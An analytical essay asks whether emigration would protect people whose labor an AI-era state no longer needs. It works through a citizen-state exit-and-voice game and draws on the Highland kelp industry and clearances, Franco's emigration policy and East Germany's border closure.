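# Would Leaving Protect People Whose Labor a Powerful AI-Era State No Longer Needs?

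## The claim that unneeded people could leave, and the steps it needs

States depend on their residents for taxes on their work, for soldiers and officials, and in democracies for votes. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) warn that this dependence may end. If machines come to do most of the work, a government could fund itself from what they produce, and its rulers would lose much of their reason to treat ordinary people well.

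A hopeful reply is that rulers who don't need a population would have no reason to keep it, so people could at least leave. History offers some support for this, since governments that needed workers built some of the best-known barriers to emigration, including the Berlin Wall. But the reply assumes that rulers would let people leave and that other countries would let them in.

### Why rulers might stop needing people

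*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover by machines. Its starting point is that states serve people's interests both because people steer them deliberately, through elections and other means, and because states cannot run without people. Tax revenue comes largely from people's work. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the groups its soldiers come from risks a coup. On this view, states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed capable workers and willing soldiers.

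AI could take over each of these roles. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies has less to gain from productive citizens, and one that polices with automated surveillance and weapons has less need for anyone's consent. Elections might continue but decide less and less. Kulveit and colleagues think that, at the extreme, a state might treat humans "as potential threats or inconveniences to be managed".

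Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that powerful organizations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening revolt. Machines that replace labor remove the financial motive directly. They expect the political motive to weaken too, because rulers with better surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear from a crowd.

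Both works rely on the precedent of the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A ruler with that kind of income can choose not to build schools without losing much revenue.

Income that rulers can collect without their people's work permits neglect, but some rulers who have it still spend heavily on their people, for reasons that matter later in the argument. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty. That description of Oman is hard to reconcile with a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which Drago and Laine quote. Oman and Equatorial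 Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one autocratic ruler from the 1970s on. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most of the population stayed very poor.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) argue in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* that resource money mainly hinders countries from becoming democracies and need not harm a working democracy. They point to Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, where the money arrived after elections and courts were firmly in place. If AI income behaves like oil income, established democracies would be in less danger than dictatorships. Drago and Laine accept the Norwegian case but doubt that it will carry over to AI. Oil runs out,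 and an oil state still needs people to administer and defend it, while a state with sufficiently capable machines might not.

### When labor counts as useless

Labor is economically useless to rulers when its product is worth less to them than the cost of supporting and governing the worker. This is a stricter test than a low wage. A man who earns little but feeds himself and gives no trouble may still be worth something to a government, and a better-paid one may cost more than he brings in if the government has to watch him closely. The forum essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* uses a market test instead. It defines labor-replacing AI as AI that leaves most paid human tasks without any significant market value. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any work people can do.)

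Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which each kind of valuable work can be done with some finite amount of computing power, or "compute", and the supply of compute grows without limit. Wages stay above zero in this economy because compute is always scarce enough to have a price. Suppose an hour of a bookkeeper's work would take 1,000 units of compute to replicate, and each unit could produce two cents' worth of output elsewhere. The bookkeeper then saves the economy $20 an hour, and the wage settles at that amount. Some work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may never be worth automating, but it pays less than the value of the compute needed to replicate it, because employers would automate it if it paid more.

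Labor's share of total income, however, goes to zero, because what people can add is fixed by their number and skill while compute keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second and that all machines together might one day perform 10^54, up from about 10^21 now. Ten billion brains at the top of the range would perform 10^28, or one part in 10^26 of that future machine total.

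Restrepo argues that total wages would end up no lower than before AGI, since a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. On those assumptions most workers could still pay for their keep, and a government could still make a small profit by taxing them, though too little to matter to it. The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is scarce too, the zone has to compete for them with the AI economy, and wages could fall below their pre-AGI level. Restrepo thinks the scope for this is limited because AI would help to expand the supply of both. So labor might become useless in the strict sense, depending partly on the price of food and land. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* raises the worry that a basic income for everyone may be fragile once citizens' labor is "comparatively worthless",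 because the state would be supporting people it could do without. That worry applies even if labor doesn't become useless in the strict sense.

Labor has not reached either point in 2026. If half of all workers stopped today, as Restrepo notes, the economy would collapse.

### The five steps

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument that people a state no longer needs could protect themselves by leaving. Kulveit and colleagues list elections, protest, revolt and officials who refuse orders as restraints on states, but not emigration. Drago and Laine describe technology companies that offer lavish benefits to stop employees from leaving for a competitor, but when they discuss citizens, they turn to votes and revolt. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction of an implicit one, broken into the claims that must all be true for it to work.

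1. Rulers block emigration mainly to keep labor, taxes and soldiers.
2. Once rulers no longer need these, they gain nothing by holding people.
3. So they let people go on bearable terms.
4. Some other place admits them.
5. That place goes on treating them well.

"Bearable terms" in step 3 should mean at least that people can go alive, with their families, and with enough property to start again.

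The closest scholarly version of steps 1 to 3 is in the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). He notes that European governments long prohibited emigration under absolute monarchy, then allowed it freely in the nineteenth century. He argues that emigration suited governments by then because it slowed population growth and the crowding of towns, carried off many of the discontented, and never grew large enough to leave expanding industries short of workers. He also mentions a theory, which he finds plausible in some settings, that lords turned to slavery where unoccupied land was plentiful, because workers who could leave for a plot of their own were hard to keep. Both points fit the idea that rulers keep people from leaving when they need their labor.

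The nineteenth century is still an imperfect model for the future the reply concerns. Governments then had more workers than they needed, but they still needed some. Emigrants also had somewhere to go, mostly in America, so step 4 was easily met.

A closer recent parallel is Patchwork, a scheme the American blogger Curtis Yarvin proposed under the name Mencius Moldbug. *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021) examines his ideas alongside those of Nick Land, Peter Thiel and Patri Friedman. Yarvin would replace existing governments with tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny sovereign countries, each run by a company that need not consider its residents' opinions. Residents who dislike the company would move. Kevin Carson, an anarchist critic, quotes Yarvin's summary of the design as all "exit" and no "voice", and objects that freedom requires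 more than a choice of landlord.

Patchwork is a proposal for how the world should work, and it relies on companies wanting residents. According to a reader's review by The Weaver Reads, a resident may leave only if another realm will accept him, and Yarvin suggests imprisoning those whom nobody will take and giving them a life in virtual reality. This account is secondhand and deserves some caution, but the weak point of any system in which moving is the only protection is that somebody has to want the person who moves.

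The forum post *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* urges people who let an AI improve itself to preserve a place for those who would rather live without it. It does not predict that such a place will exist, and those with the power to provide one might not do so.

International law recognizes a right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. In a philosophy dissertation, Sam (2021) pairs the right to leave with a right to renounce one's citizenship.

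### Leaving as a threat and leaving as an escape

The terms exit and voice come from Hirschman, who first applied them to customers and firms. A customer unhappy with a product can buy elsewhere, which is exit, or complain, which is voice. Applied to states, exit means moving out of the territory, and voice means trying to change the state's conduct from within, by voting, protest, petition or revolt.

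Leaving can protect people in two ways. It works as a threat when rulers treat people better to stop them from going. Hirschman quotes the French statesman Turgot, who wrote in 1778 of his hope that the refuge America offered would force European governments to be "just and enlightened". Turgot was thinking of a state as a firm that improves its product when customers leave. The threat protects those who stay as well as those who might go. Leaving works as an escape when people are protected simply by being somewhere else. This requires only that the old rulers not prevent it, and it does little for anyone who stays behind.

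Ireland in the 1950s seems to be a case of the threat of leaving at work, although nobody organized it. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 people in every thousand left each year, mostly for Britain. Politicians began to speak of a dying country, and in 1958 parliament accepted, without opposition, an economic plan that aimed to give people reasons to stay. Emigration then fell, but Hirschman is cautious about crediting the plan because Britain's economy was also weakening and offered fewer jobs. East Germany faced a similar loss in the same years and closed its border instead. Rulers who don't want to lose people may therefore either improve conditions or stop them from leaving, and how well the threat protects people depends largely on which they choose.

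Rulers who do not mind people leaving have no reason to react in either way. Hirschman supposes that when somebody leaves a small band after a quarrel, those who remain probably think "good riddance". Step 2 predicts the same reaction when whole populations leave. Anyone who makes the hopeful reply has therefore given up on leaving as a threat and is counting entirely on it as an escape.

In an economy of machines, the people who could still hurt a government by leaving would be the owners of the machines. Hirschman describes a long line of writers, including Montesquieu, who welcomed the spread of movable wealth because a prince could not easily seize what its owner could send abroad. He adds that in his own time capital flight often served to block taxes on the rich. A government that wanted to support its unneeded citizens by taxing AI companies could face the same difficulty.

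### A game between a citizen and a state

Clark and colleagues turned Hirschman's ideas into a formal game that shows where the two kinds of protection differ. They count any withdrawal of support as exit, including voting for the opposition or moving money, but here exit means leaving the country.

Before the game starts, the state has taken something from a citizen, such as tax money, a plot of land or a civil right, whose value is set at 1. The citizen can put up with the loss, leave, or protest. If she protests, the state either returns what it took or ignores her, in which case she decides again whether to leave or stay. The outcome also depends on three other numbers. L is the value to the state of a citizen who stays, E is what the citizen gets by leaving, and c is what she loses by protesting, in time or safety.

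Let E = 0.3 and c = 0.2, so life abroad recovers less than a third of what she lost. The table gives everyone's payoffs when the state values her highly (L = 2) and when it hardly needs her (L = 0.1).

| What happens | Citizen gets | State gets if L = 2 | State gets if L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She puts up with the loss | 0 | 3 | 1.1 |
| She leaves at once | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| She protests and the state gives way | 0.8 | 2 | 0.1 |
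| She protests, the state ignores her, she leaves | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| She protests, the state ignores her, she stays | −0.2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. A citizen whom the state has ignored does better by leaving (0.1) than by staying (−0.2), so the state knows that she will go. With L = 2, the state gets 2 by giving way and 1 by losing her, so it gives way. She foresees this, protests, and ends with 0.8. With L = 0.1, the state gets only 0.1 by giving way and still gets 1 by letting her go, so it would ignore her protest. She foresees this and leaves at once, which gives her 0.3 instead of the 0.1 she would have if she protested first.

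Clark and colleagues call a state dependent when L is greater than 1, meaning that it values the citizen's staying more than the benefit it took from her. In a longer version of the game, the state first chooses whether to take the benefit at all. If a dependent state faces a citizen who can leave, it takes nothing, because it would only have to give the benefit back after a costly protest. She keeps the full 1 without having to protest. A state that does not depend on her takes the benefit even if she can leave.

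The citizen of the dependent state gets nearly all of her protection from what her rulers would lose, while the other citizen's only protection is E. This second citizen's rulers have no stake in the size of E, which depends on whether another country lets her in and how it treats her afterwards (steps 4 and 5).

She also does worse if she wrongly thinks her government still needs her. She protests, the state ignores her, and she leaves with 0.1 when she could have had 0.3. People used to a responsive government could easily make this mistake as its need for them faded.

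Two assumptions limit what the game can show about the future. Clark and colleagues assume L is positive, so a citizen who stays is always worth something to the state, and they give the state no move that closes the border. They mention the Berlin Wall, but as an event outside the game that took away East Germans' option to leave.

If the state can close its border, it can take the benefit and still keep the citizen, which is worth 1 + L. With L = 2, the state gets 3 behind a closed border and 2 with an open one, so closing it is worth 1. With L = 0.1, the state gets 1.1 instead of 1, so closing the border is worth only 0.1. A state that needs people would therefore pay up to ten times as much to close its border. This supports steps 1 and 2 reasonably well, but a state that gains almost nothing by holding people will leave its border open only if holding them costs something. The automated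 surveillance that would make soldiers unnecessary would also make borders cheaper to guard. If the cost of a closed border fell below 0.1, even the state with L = 0.1 would close it.

Now suppose that people are a burden, with L = −0.5. A citizen who stays leaves the state with 0.5, and one who goes leaves it with 1. The state wants her gone and would pay up to 0.5 to make that happen. This supports the hopeful reply less than it first seems to, because the state's gain does not depend on what happens to her afterwards. Suppose no country will have her and E is −0.4. She would rather stay and bear her loss, but the state still gains 0.5 by expelling her. The same gain that makes rulers willing to release people makes them willing to expel them, whether or not the terms are bearable. The calculation also leaves out confinement and killing, which are other ways for a state to get rid of someone.

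E is unlikely to stay at 0.3, either. Clark and colleagues note that skilled workers usually have better exits than unskilled ones because they can find other jobs more easily. If machines do the work in every country, foreign employers have no more use for the emigrant than her own government has. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) also warns, drawing on evidence about financially dependent spouses and the Gulf states, that people who live on support from others may lose the ability to leave a bad arrangement. So the change that lowers L at home may lower E too. If E falls to zero or below, the citizen in the game can neither threaten to leave nor escape by leaving.

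### Whether people who cannot leave fight harder

A serious objection is that closed exits may make people stronger, because people who cannot leave have to stand and fight. Clark and colleagues report that Hirschman later held that voice ought to matter most where exit is impossible or very difficult. They disagree, and in their game protest never works without a believable threat to leave. But they reach that result by treating the problem of how people come to act together as absent or already solved.

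If people can protest, hard exits may help them organize. Suppose a dictator multiplies the price of water by five. Nobody can do without water or buy it from a rival, so each person has a strong reason to join a protest once enough others have joined. People who stay in one place for years also know their neighbors, and protests usually spread through such ties. Where leaving is possible but difficult, too few people leave to worry the government and too few of those who stay are angry enough to organize, so people could be worse off than if leaving were either easy or nearly impossible. A government can also learn from protests that it is taking too much, and it has good reason to learn this before a revolt if it wants taxes next year.

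When the state needs nobody, the part about information mostly stops applying. Rulers who expect no taxes from a group do not need to know how much it can bear, except to see a revolt coming. Strikes and refusals to pay tax lose their force for the same reason. People's remaining leverage is the harm they can do by disorder, sabotage or armed revolt.

The game can be extended to cover this case. Clark and colleagues' longer version includes harm from protest, but the state suffers that harm whether or not it concedes, so the harm never affects the state's choice. Let d instead be a harm that stops when the state concedes. With the exit closed, the state gets L if it concedes and 1 + L − d if it refuses, so it concedes whenever d is greater than 1, whatever the value of L. So far the objection holds, because people whom nobody needs can win if they can do enough damage.

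The objection can fail when the state can also remove the protesters. Suppose removing them lowers the state's payoff by 0.5 and it keeps what it took, which leaves it with 0.5, and let d be 1.5. The state with L = 2 gets 2 by conceding, 1.5 by refusing and 0.5 by removing them, so it concedes. The state with L = 0.1 gets 0.1 by conceding, −0.4 by refusing and 0.5 by removing them, so it removes them. The people are equally angry and equally able to do harm in both cases, but those in the dependent state are safe because their rulers need them. The objection therefore holds for an unneeded population only where removal is difficult or expensive.

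There is evidence on the hopeful side from Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies, whose rulers built welfare states even though they had oil and little need of their people's taxes. Eibl and Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, explain this by credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the pattern would protect people from AI-rich rulers. They argue that the incentive to neglect people remains, that rulers can take back concessions they made under pressure, and that surveillance and drones would let a state detect and defeat nearly any uprising.

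The worry that rulers will go back on their concessions looks weaker than the others, since Oman's child mortality was still falling after four decades. The point about surveillance and drones is a forecast, but it matters most because better policing changes both of the quantities that decide the case, reducing the harm that protesters can do and making them easier to remove. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments have so far needed people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. As long as that is true, removing a large part of the population is risky for rulers who have no economic use for it.

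Elections are another exception, because a vote is worth something to a politician whatever the voter earns. Clark and colleagues' definition of L includes political support alongside investment, so in a working democracy L could stay high after labor had lost its value. The hopeful reply matters most for people who have no vote or whose votes do not count.

Even where revolt remains possible, open borders may weaken it. Hirschman thinks the ships leaving Europe in the nineteenth century carried many actual or potential anarchists, socialists and reformers. He cites a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. So rulers who fear a revolt and have no use for the rebels have a reason to let them go, and the people who stay lose some of their most determined allies. Hirschman also sees a possible benefit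 for those who stay, since several of the states that lost the most people extended the vote in those years, perhaps because emigration had made it safer. But those governments still wanted the labor of the people who remained.

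## The Scottish Highlands: emigration opposed, then promoted, as labor lost value

Around 1800, landlords in the western Scottish Highlands and the Hebrides, the islands off Scotland's west coast, tried hard to stop their tenants emigrating. Fifty years later, after the price of the main product their tenants made for them had collapsed, many landlords were paying for tenants' passages overseas. This change matches the prediction in steps 1 to 3 of the hopeful reply.

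The landlords owned the land and had influence in Parliament, but they were not a state. A Highlander could move to Glasgow without anyone's permission, and Britain still needed workers. The case is evidence of how powerful people behave when they stop needing one group's labor in a country where others still have some use for it.

### Kelp and its need for hands

In this trade, "kelp" meant the hard ash left after burning seaweed. Linen bleachers, soapmakers and glassmakers needed the alkali it contained. They could also use potash, made from wood ash in Russia or North America, or barilla, the ash of a Spanish shrub, but wars interrupted those supplies and from 1780 the government taxed barilla. Warde's *Tiree*, a history of one Hebridean island, puts the price of kelp at £2 a ton around 1750, £8 during the American war, £10 around 1800 and £20 in 1810. The Highlands and Islands were then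 sending 20,000 tons south each year.

Making kelp took a lot of labor. Families cut seaweed from the rocks at low tide, sometimes at night and often standing waist-deep in cold water. They carried it up the shore, dried it and melted it in stone-lined pits over peat fires. Twenty tons of seaweed yielded about one ton of kelp. According to Bumsted's *Scottish Emigration to the Maritimes 1770-1815* (1981), the dry season was so short that few families could make more than four tons a year. A landlord who wanted more kelp therefore needed more families. At its height the industry employed around 10,000 families, according to an estimate on the heritage website The Past.

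Landlords typically kept the rights to the seaweed and sold the finished kelp to merchants. Bumsted puts their costs at no more than £3 a ton for making the kelp and another £2 for shipping and handling. At the 1810 price, that left them about £15 a ton, so a family that made four tons earned at most £12 and the landlord about £60.

The Duke of Argyll changed his plans for his island of Tiree because of these profits. From 1771 his managers had tried to merge its small farms into a few large ones, which would have left many islanders without land, and they considered emigration as one way to deal with the people displaced. Around 1790 the Duke realized how much kelp might earn him. He then divided land near the shore into crofts, smallholdings too small to feed a family, so that the tenants also had to make kelp. Tiree's tenants had paid £852 of their rent in barley and whisky money in 1770–71.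 In 1805–06 they paid £2,606, entirely in kelp.

### Landlords against emigration

Bumsted estimates that about 7,000 Highlanders left for North America between 1801 and 1803. Most chose to leave, and landlords and their managers were furious. They and the government feared losing kelp workers and soldiers. The Highlands supplied the army with far more men than the region's population would suggest.

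Tenants had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. A tenant who demanded better terms on his own could lose his land when the estate next reallocated its farms, but a landlord could not so easily replace a whole district. Bumsted finds that conditions on the kelp estates improved while mass emigration seemed likely, and that many of the tenants who threatened to leave were knowingly using the threat as leverage. The threat worked here, as it later did in Ireland, while landlords needed the tenants.

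Lord Selkirk, who organized Highland settlements in Canada, thought the landlords were mistaken about their own interests. Electric Scotland's *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands* reproduces his argument from 1805. Kelp kept people busy for only a few weeks a year, and to keep them available, landlords had to rent them land for less than it was worth. Selkirk expected landlords to do better by paying full wages for kelp and charging full rents. He thought the people who profited from cheap labor were estate managers and larger tenants, who employed workers themselves and whose advice absent landlords trusted. He also mentions feudal pride in having many dependants and the wish to go on raising soldiers.

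Selkirk was recruiting emigrants, so he had reason to tell landlords that losing tenants would not harm them. Landlords' profits from kelp at its peak suggest that they understood their interests better than he acknowledged. But if he was even partly right about pride, step 1 is too simple, because pride doesn't disappear when labor loses its value. It lasted longest on the remote islands of St Kilda. When a third of the people there left for Australia in the early 1850s, their landlord went with them as far as Glasgow and begged them to stay.

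### The Passenger Vessels Act of 1803

Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act in 1803 without a debate. It limited ships to one passenger for every two tons of their size and set a minimum diet, including about three pounds of beef or pork a week per person. The Highland Society, an improvement society that spoke largely for landowners, had asked for seven pounds of meat, saying it wanted to protect emigrants from greedy shipping contractors.

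Selkirk belonged to the Society but did not believe this was its main motive. In another chapter on Electric Scotland, he points out that official surveys had found Highland farming families who ate less than five pounds of meat a year. The space rule gave emigrants nearly twice the room that the government gave its troops at sea, and it counted a baby as an adult. The Society's most shocking evidence was a hearsay report that 53 passengers had died in 1801 on a ship it never named.

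Bumsted does describe real abuses by contractors, who overcrowded their ships, often supplied poor food and sometimes had epidemics on board. An older article, *The Humanitarian Movement of the Early Nineteenth Century to Remedy Abuses* (2009), treats the regulation of emigrant ships as a humanitarian cause, and some supporters of the Act may well have seen it that way. But Bumsted finds that Scotland's ruling classes privately admitted that the Act's purpose was to keep people from leaving until a program of road and canal building could give them work.

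The events of 1827 point the same way. By then landlords wanted people to leave, and according to Auer's *Emigration*, they pressed the government until it removed the restrictions. The voyage was as dangerous as before, but the landlords' concern for emigrants' comfort had ended at about the same time as their need for workers. Free-trade opinion may also have contributed to the repeal.

The Act raised the adult fare from about £4 to perhaps double that. Emigration continued, because ships on their way to fetch Canadian timber took passengers rather than sail empty, but the people the Act stopped were mostly poor. Moving a typical family had cost £30, without livestock, in one venture that the Catholic Church paid for in the 1770s. A poor family could expect to raise no more than £5 by selling everything it owned. The Act therefore tended to keep poor families in the Highlands, and these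 were the families landlords would later most want to be rid of.

### After the price fell

Kelp prices began to fall in 1811. Peace brought back foreign competition, the government cut the duty on barilla in the early 1820s and abolished the salt tax in 1825, and Liverpool manufacturers began making soda from salt on a large scale. Warde gives a price of just over £9 a ton in 1823 and £3 13s in 1828. At the 1828 price, a landlord who still paid £3 for making a ton and £2 for shipping it would have lost £1 7s. But landlords cut pay, and a South Uist parish account quoted in Turnbull's *The Islands Skelped by Kelp* (2024) records a fall from as much as £3 3s a ton to £2.

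Auer dates the landlords' change of mind to the 1820s. The price of kelp alone does not explain it, because kelp sold for nearly as much in 1823 as in 1800, when landlords had fought emigration bitterly. Cattle prices had also fallen, thousands of soldiers had come home, and the kelp boom had left a much larger population. Tiree's population rose from 2,776 in 1802 to 4,453 in 1831, according to figures from the historian T. M. Devine that Tiree Genealogy reproduces. Each additional worker was worth less than before, and landlords who had once tried to keep these people began to call them "redundant".

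Many landlords turned to sheep, which needed far fewer people. The evictions that made room for sheep farms and other large holdings are known as the Highland Clearances. In the early clearances, landlords often moved tenants to the coast to fish or make kelp instead of sending them abroad. Richards (2007) notes in *Debating the Highland Clearances* that many displaced people resettled within the region, whose population kept rising until 1851. So for about a generation after kelp failed, most of the people whose labor had lost its value stayed in the region. The restrictions on emigration had ended, but few could afford the fare.

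Landlords could tolerate people they didn't need, as happened in Coigach, a district on the northwest coast. In 1838 the estate manager counted 1,512 people there, and another 500 squatters, living on 450 acres of cropland, and thought the landlord would be better off without them. Yet when harvests failed from 1835 to 1837, the landlord had imported meal and let rents go unpaid, and a Glasgow charity had supplied the rest of the relief. No one is known to have starved. *Poverty and Survival in Nineteenth Century Coigach* (Richards 1994) attributes the landlord's restraint to humanity, the shame that deaths on an estate would bring, and perhaps fear of physical resistance. Conscience thus protected the people of Coigach without their having to leave, and in the 1880s political campaigning won crofters legal security on their land.

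### The famine and the paid passages

In 1846 potato blight ruined crops across about three-quarters of the crofting region and put some 200,000 people at risk. The government pressed landlords to feed their tenants, and charities gave out meal in return for work until their money ran low in 1850. Deaths rose sharply in the first winter, but relatively few people starved, unlike in Ireland. Historians disagree about how much credit landlords deserve. Tiree Genealogy contrasts James Hunter's harsh verdict with Devine's more favorable one, which rests partly on a survey of 59 landowners.

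The famine made unprofitable tenants expensive to support. James Matheson, who owned the island of Lewis, spent £33,000 on relief for his tenants in three years. Landlords also feared that the government would make them fund permanent poor relief from their estates. In the game between citizen and state, L had fallen from slightly above zero to below it, so landlords should have been willing to pay for people to leave. Matheson sponsored 3,200 emigrants to Canada and Australia between 1851 and 1853, according to Genealogy SA's *Scottish Migration Factsheet*. If each passage cost about £5, the Canadian fare of the 1820s, the total would have been £16,000, about half of what he had spent on relief. This is only a rough estimate, because fares had changed by then.

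Highland landlords paid for more than 16,000 people to emigrate. From 1851, the Emigration Advances Act let them borrow public money for this at reduced rates. The Highland and Island Emigration Society, founded in 1852 with senior officials among its leaders, helped landlords who agreed to pay a third of the fare. One landlord thought it would be "absolute insanity" to miss the chance to shed surplus people.

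The Society sent about 5,000 people to Australia between 1852 and 1857. Australia was much more expensive to reach than Canada, with fares above £30 a head in the mid-1820s, though they fell considerably later. Emigrants had to repay the Society's share. According to records described by Scotland's People, the national genealogy service, a couple with four daughters signed a promise to repay £14, or about £2 7s each, and another family of four owed £13. These sums were probably well below the full cost, but £14 was more than a kelp-making family could have earned in a good season at the height of the boom.

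### Choice, pressure and force

Many wanted to go. In Skye the Society had 200 applications by mid-April 1852 and a list of 3,000 emigrants a month later. In Barra, the parish board reported in 1851 that more than half the population would emigrate if they had the means. The board had to support the poor, so it stood to gain from their leaving, but the claim is plausible because most of the island was living on relief.

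Those in charge also made staying harder. Charles Trevelyan, the senior Treasury official who helped found the Society, believed Highlanders would never emigrate while other people fed them, and he returned a £20 donation because the donor meant it for immediate relief. On Lewis, Matheson's agents reminded tenants that they owed rent and could be evicted. A witness later said that the police had not rounded anyone up, but that people in arrears had to go. People who depend on others' support are easy to pressure, because whoever provides it can force them out by withdrawing it.

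Some landlords used force. Richards (2007) counts the evictions in Skye in 1853 and at Knoydart in 1855 among the clear cases of landlords removing people against their will. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny, one of the richest men in Scotland, shipped about 1,700 tenants from Barra and South Uist to Quebec. Passengers on the last ship signed a statement saying that he had lured them with false promises of work and free onward travel. They also said that Gordon's manager and a policeman had forced twenty people aboard after they changed their minds.

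Gordon's tenants reached Canada half-starved and some of them nearly naked, and the Canadian authorities had to spend £670 moving them to places where they might find work. Matheson's tenants had clothes for the voyage, a week's food on arrival and free travel to their destination, and the Duke of Sutherland's tenants landed with money to buy farms. Gordon's tenants did not get the bearable terms that step 3 requires. The terms depended mostly on how much each landlord was willing to spend on people who would never be useful to him again.

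Those who had left against their landlords' wishes fifty years earlier were generally better off. They sold their livestock, paid their own fares and, by the Highland Society's own estimate, even the poorest families took about £10 with them. The later loss of income that made landlords willing to let people go also left those people with little to take.

### The voyage and the landing

Passengers on the Society's emigration scheme faced a voyage of three months or more. Scotland's People lists deaths on several of the ships, though not all the passengers on those ships were Highlanders.

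| Ship | Passengers | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Araminta* | 365 | 27 | 7% |
| *Hercules* | 756 | 56 | 7% |
| *Ontario* | 309 | 34 | 11% |
| *Ticonderoga* | 795 | 168 | 21% |

The figure for the *Ticonderoga* includes 68 people who died in quarantine on a beach near Melbourne. On the *Hercules*, smallpox and typhus forced a three-month stop in Ireland, where the authorities broke up families by moving passengers to other ships. Seventeen orphans went back to the Highlands. Other crossings went far better. The *Edward Johnstone*, for example, lost only two infants. After the *Ticonderoga*, the government stopped sending emigrants in ships with two passenger decks.

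At first Australia offered plenty of work because a gold rush had left the colonies short of workers. A Sydney newspaper called for thousands of emigrants who would do a good day's work, but not idlers or clerks. One Highlander wrote home that the country could take the whole population of Scotland, but later letters described irregular work and high rents. A man who had sailed on the *Araminta* told his brother that it was "murder to bring old people out here" and that a man with a weak family should stay at home, because no employer would support them.

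The Society chose people partly for skills that Australia could use and set an upper age limit. Malcolm McKinnon of Skye, whose landlord no longer needed him, still had to persuade the Society that he was useful. He gave his age as 49, although the census had recorded him as 55 the year before.

### Why there was somewhere to go

Britain's colonies wanted settlers to clear forests, herd sheep and hold territory. In 1884 the Canadian government was still advertising 160 free acres in Manitoba and assisted passages for farm workers and their families. Before 1815, Britain wanted its colonies in eastern Canada settled, but preferably by foreigners and people already in America, because it thought it needed its own people at home. It stopped objecting to their emigration when it came to see the poor as a surplus.

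Much of the land was available only because colonists had taken it from Indigenous peoples. The Mi'kmaq of Nova Scotia, where thousands of Highlanders settled, had never surrendered their land in their treaties with Britain. In Australia the colonial authorities recognized no Aboriginal title. Passenger lists described in Scotland's People's *Highland and Island Emigration Society records* show Portland Bay in Victoria as the most common port of arrival, with 1,208 people. It lay in the country of the Gunditjmara, whom settlers had fought and largely dispossessed in the years before. The Gunditjmara had no say in admitting the Highlanders, so step 4 depended partly on a colonial power's ability to open other people's land.

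### Franco's Spain

Spain's dictatorship under Francisco Franco made a similar change of policy. After winning the civil war in 1939, Franco's government restricted emigration, but it later rewrote the rules to favor sending surplus workers abroad (González Martínez, *Franco migration policy*). In 1956 it set up the Spanish Emigration Institute to organize and assist departures, mostly to countries short of labor. The government also wanted the money that emigrants would send home, an aim that Azcona (2015) stresses. It therefore still had an interest in the people it released, since a worker whom Spain could not employ might earn foreign currency for it in Germany or France.

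*Between Development and Control* (Maravall Buckwalter, Meseguer Yebra and Muñiz Mejuto, 2026) tested whether a government in that position sends away its unemployed and its troublemakers, using data on Spain's provinces from 1964 to 1976. It compared each province's assisted emigration with its unemployment, schooling, population density and political unrest. Density was the main predictor, and the Institute did not systematically favor provinces with more unemployment or less education. This fits a policy of relieving crowded areas, but it is weak evidence that officials were choosing the people the economy needed least.

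In Franco's Spain, politically troublesome provinces had less assisted emigration. Maravall Buckwalter and colleagues attribute this to the regime's fear that opposition ideas would spread among Spanish workers abroad, which it called "ideological contamination". The data cover provinces, not individuals, and the troublesome provinces may have differed in other ways that affected who applied. Still, the result doesn't fit Hirschman's account of governments that were glad to see rebels leave. Franco's officials seem to have thought that an opponent abroad could still do damage, and they used surveillance and propaganda to control the workers they had helped to emigrate.

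They could not control everyone who left. Foreign employers badly wanted workers, and the government tolerated several routes out besides the Institute's, so discontented Spaniards could leave without the Institute's help if someone abroad would hire them.

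## East Germany: workers kept in, pensioners let out

Franco's officials could choose whom to help emigrate, but they could not stop others from leaving on their own. East Germany, a communist state from 1949 to 1990, had much more control over who left. After it built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, almost nobody could leave safely without permission, and officials kept files on the people who asked for it. West Germany automatically gave entry and citizenship to any East German who arrived, so step 4 of the hopeful reply held throughout. The case therefore bears mostly on steps 1 to 3.

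### Why the border closed

After 1949 the government at first allowed free exit, partly to rid the country of what it called "fascist remnants". But about 2.7 million people, some 15 percent of the 1949 population, left over the next dozen years, and many were people the government wanted to keep. About half of those who left were under 25. Between 1954 and 1961 the country lost more than 3,000 doctors and over 15,000 engineers and technicians. Economic planners warned that the losses endangered the country's industrial plan.

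In 1952 the government made emigration illegal and began to seal the border between the two Germanys. People then left through Berlin, where they could still cross from the Soviet sector to the western ones by local train. The Wall closed that route, and departures fell from an average of about 225,000 a year to between 25,000 and 40,000.

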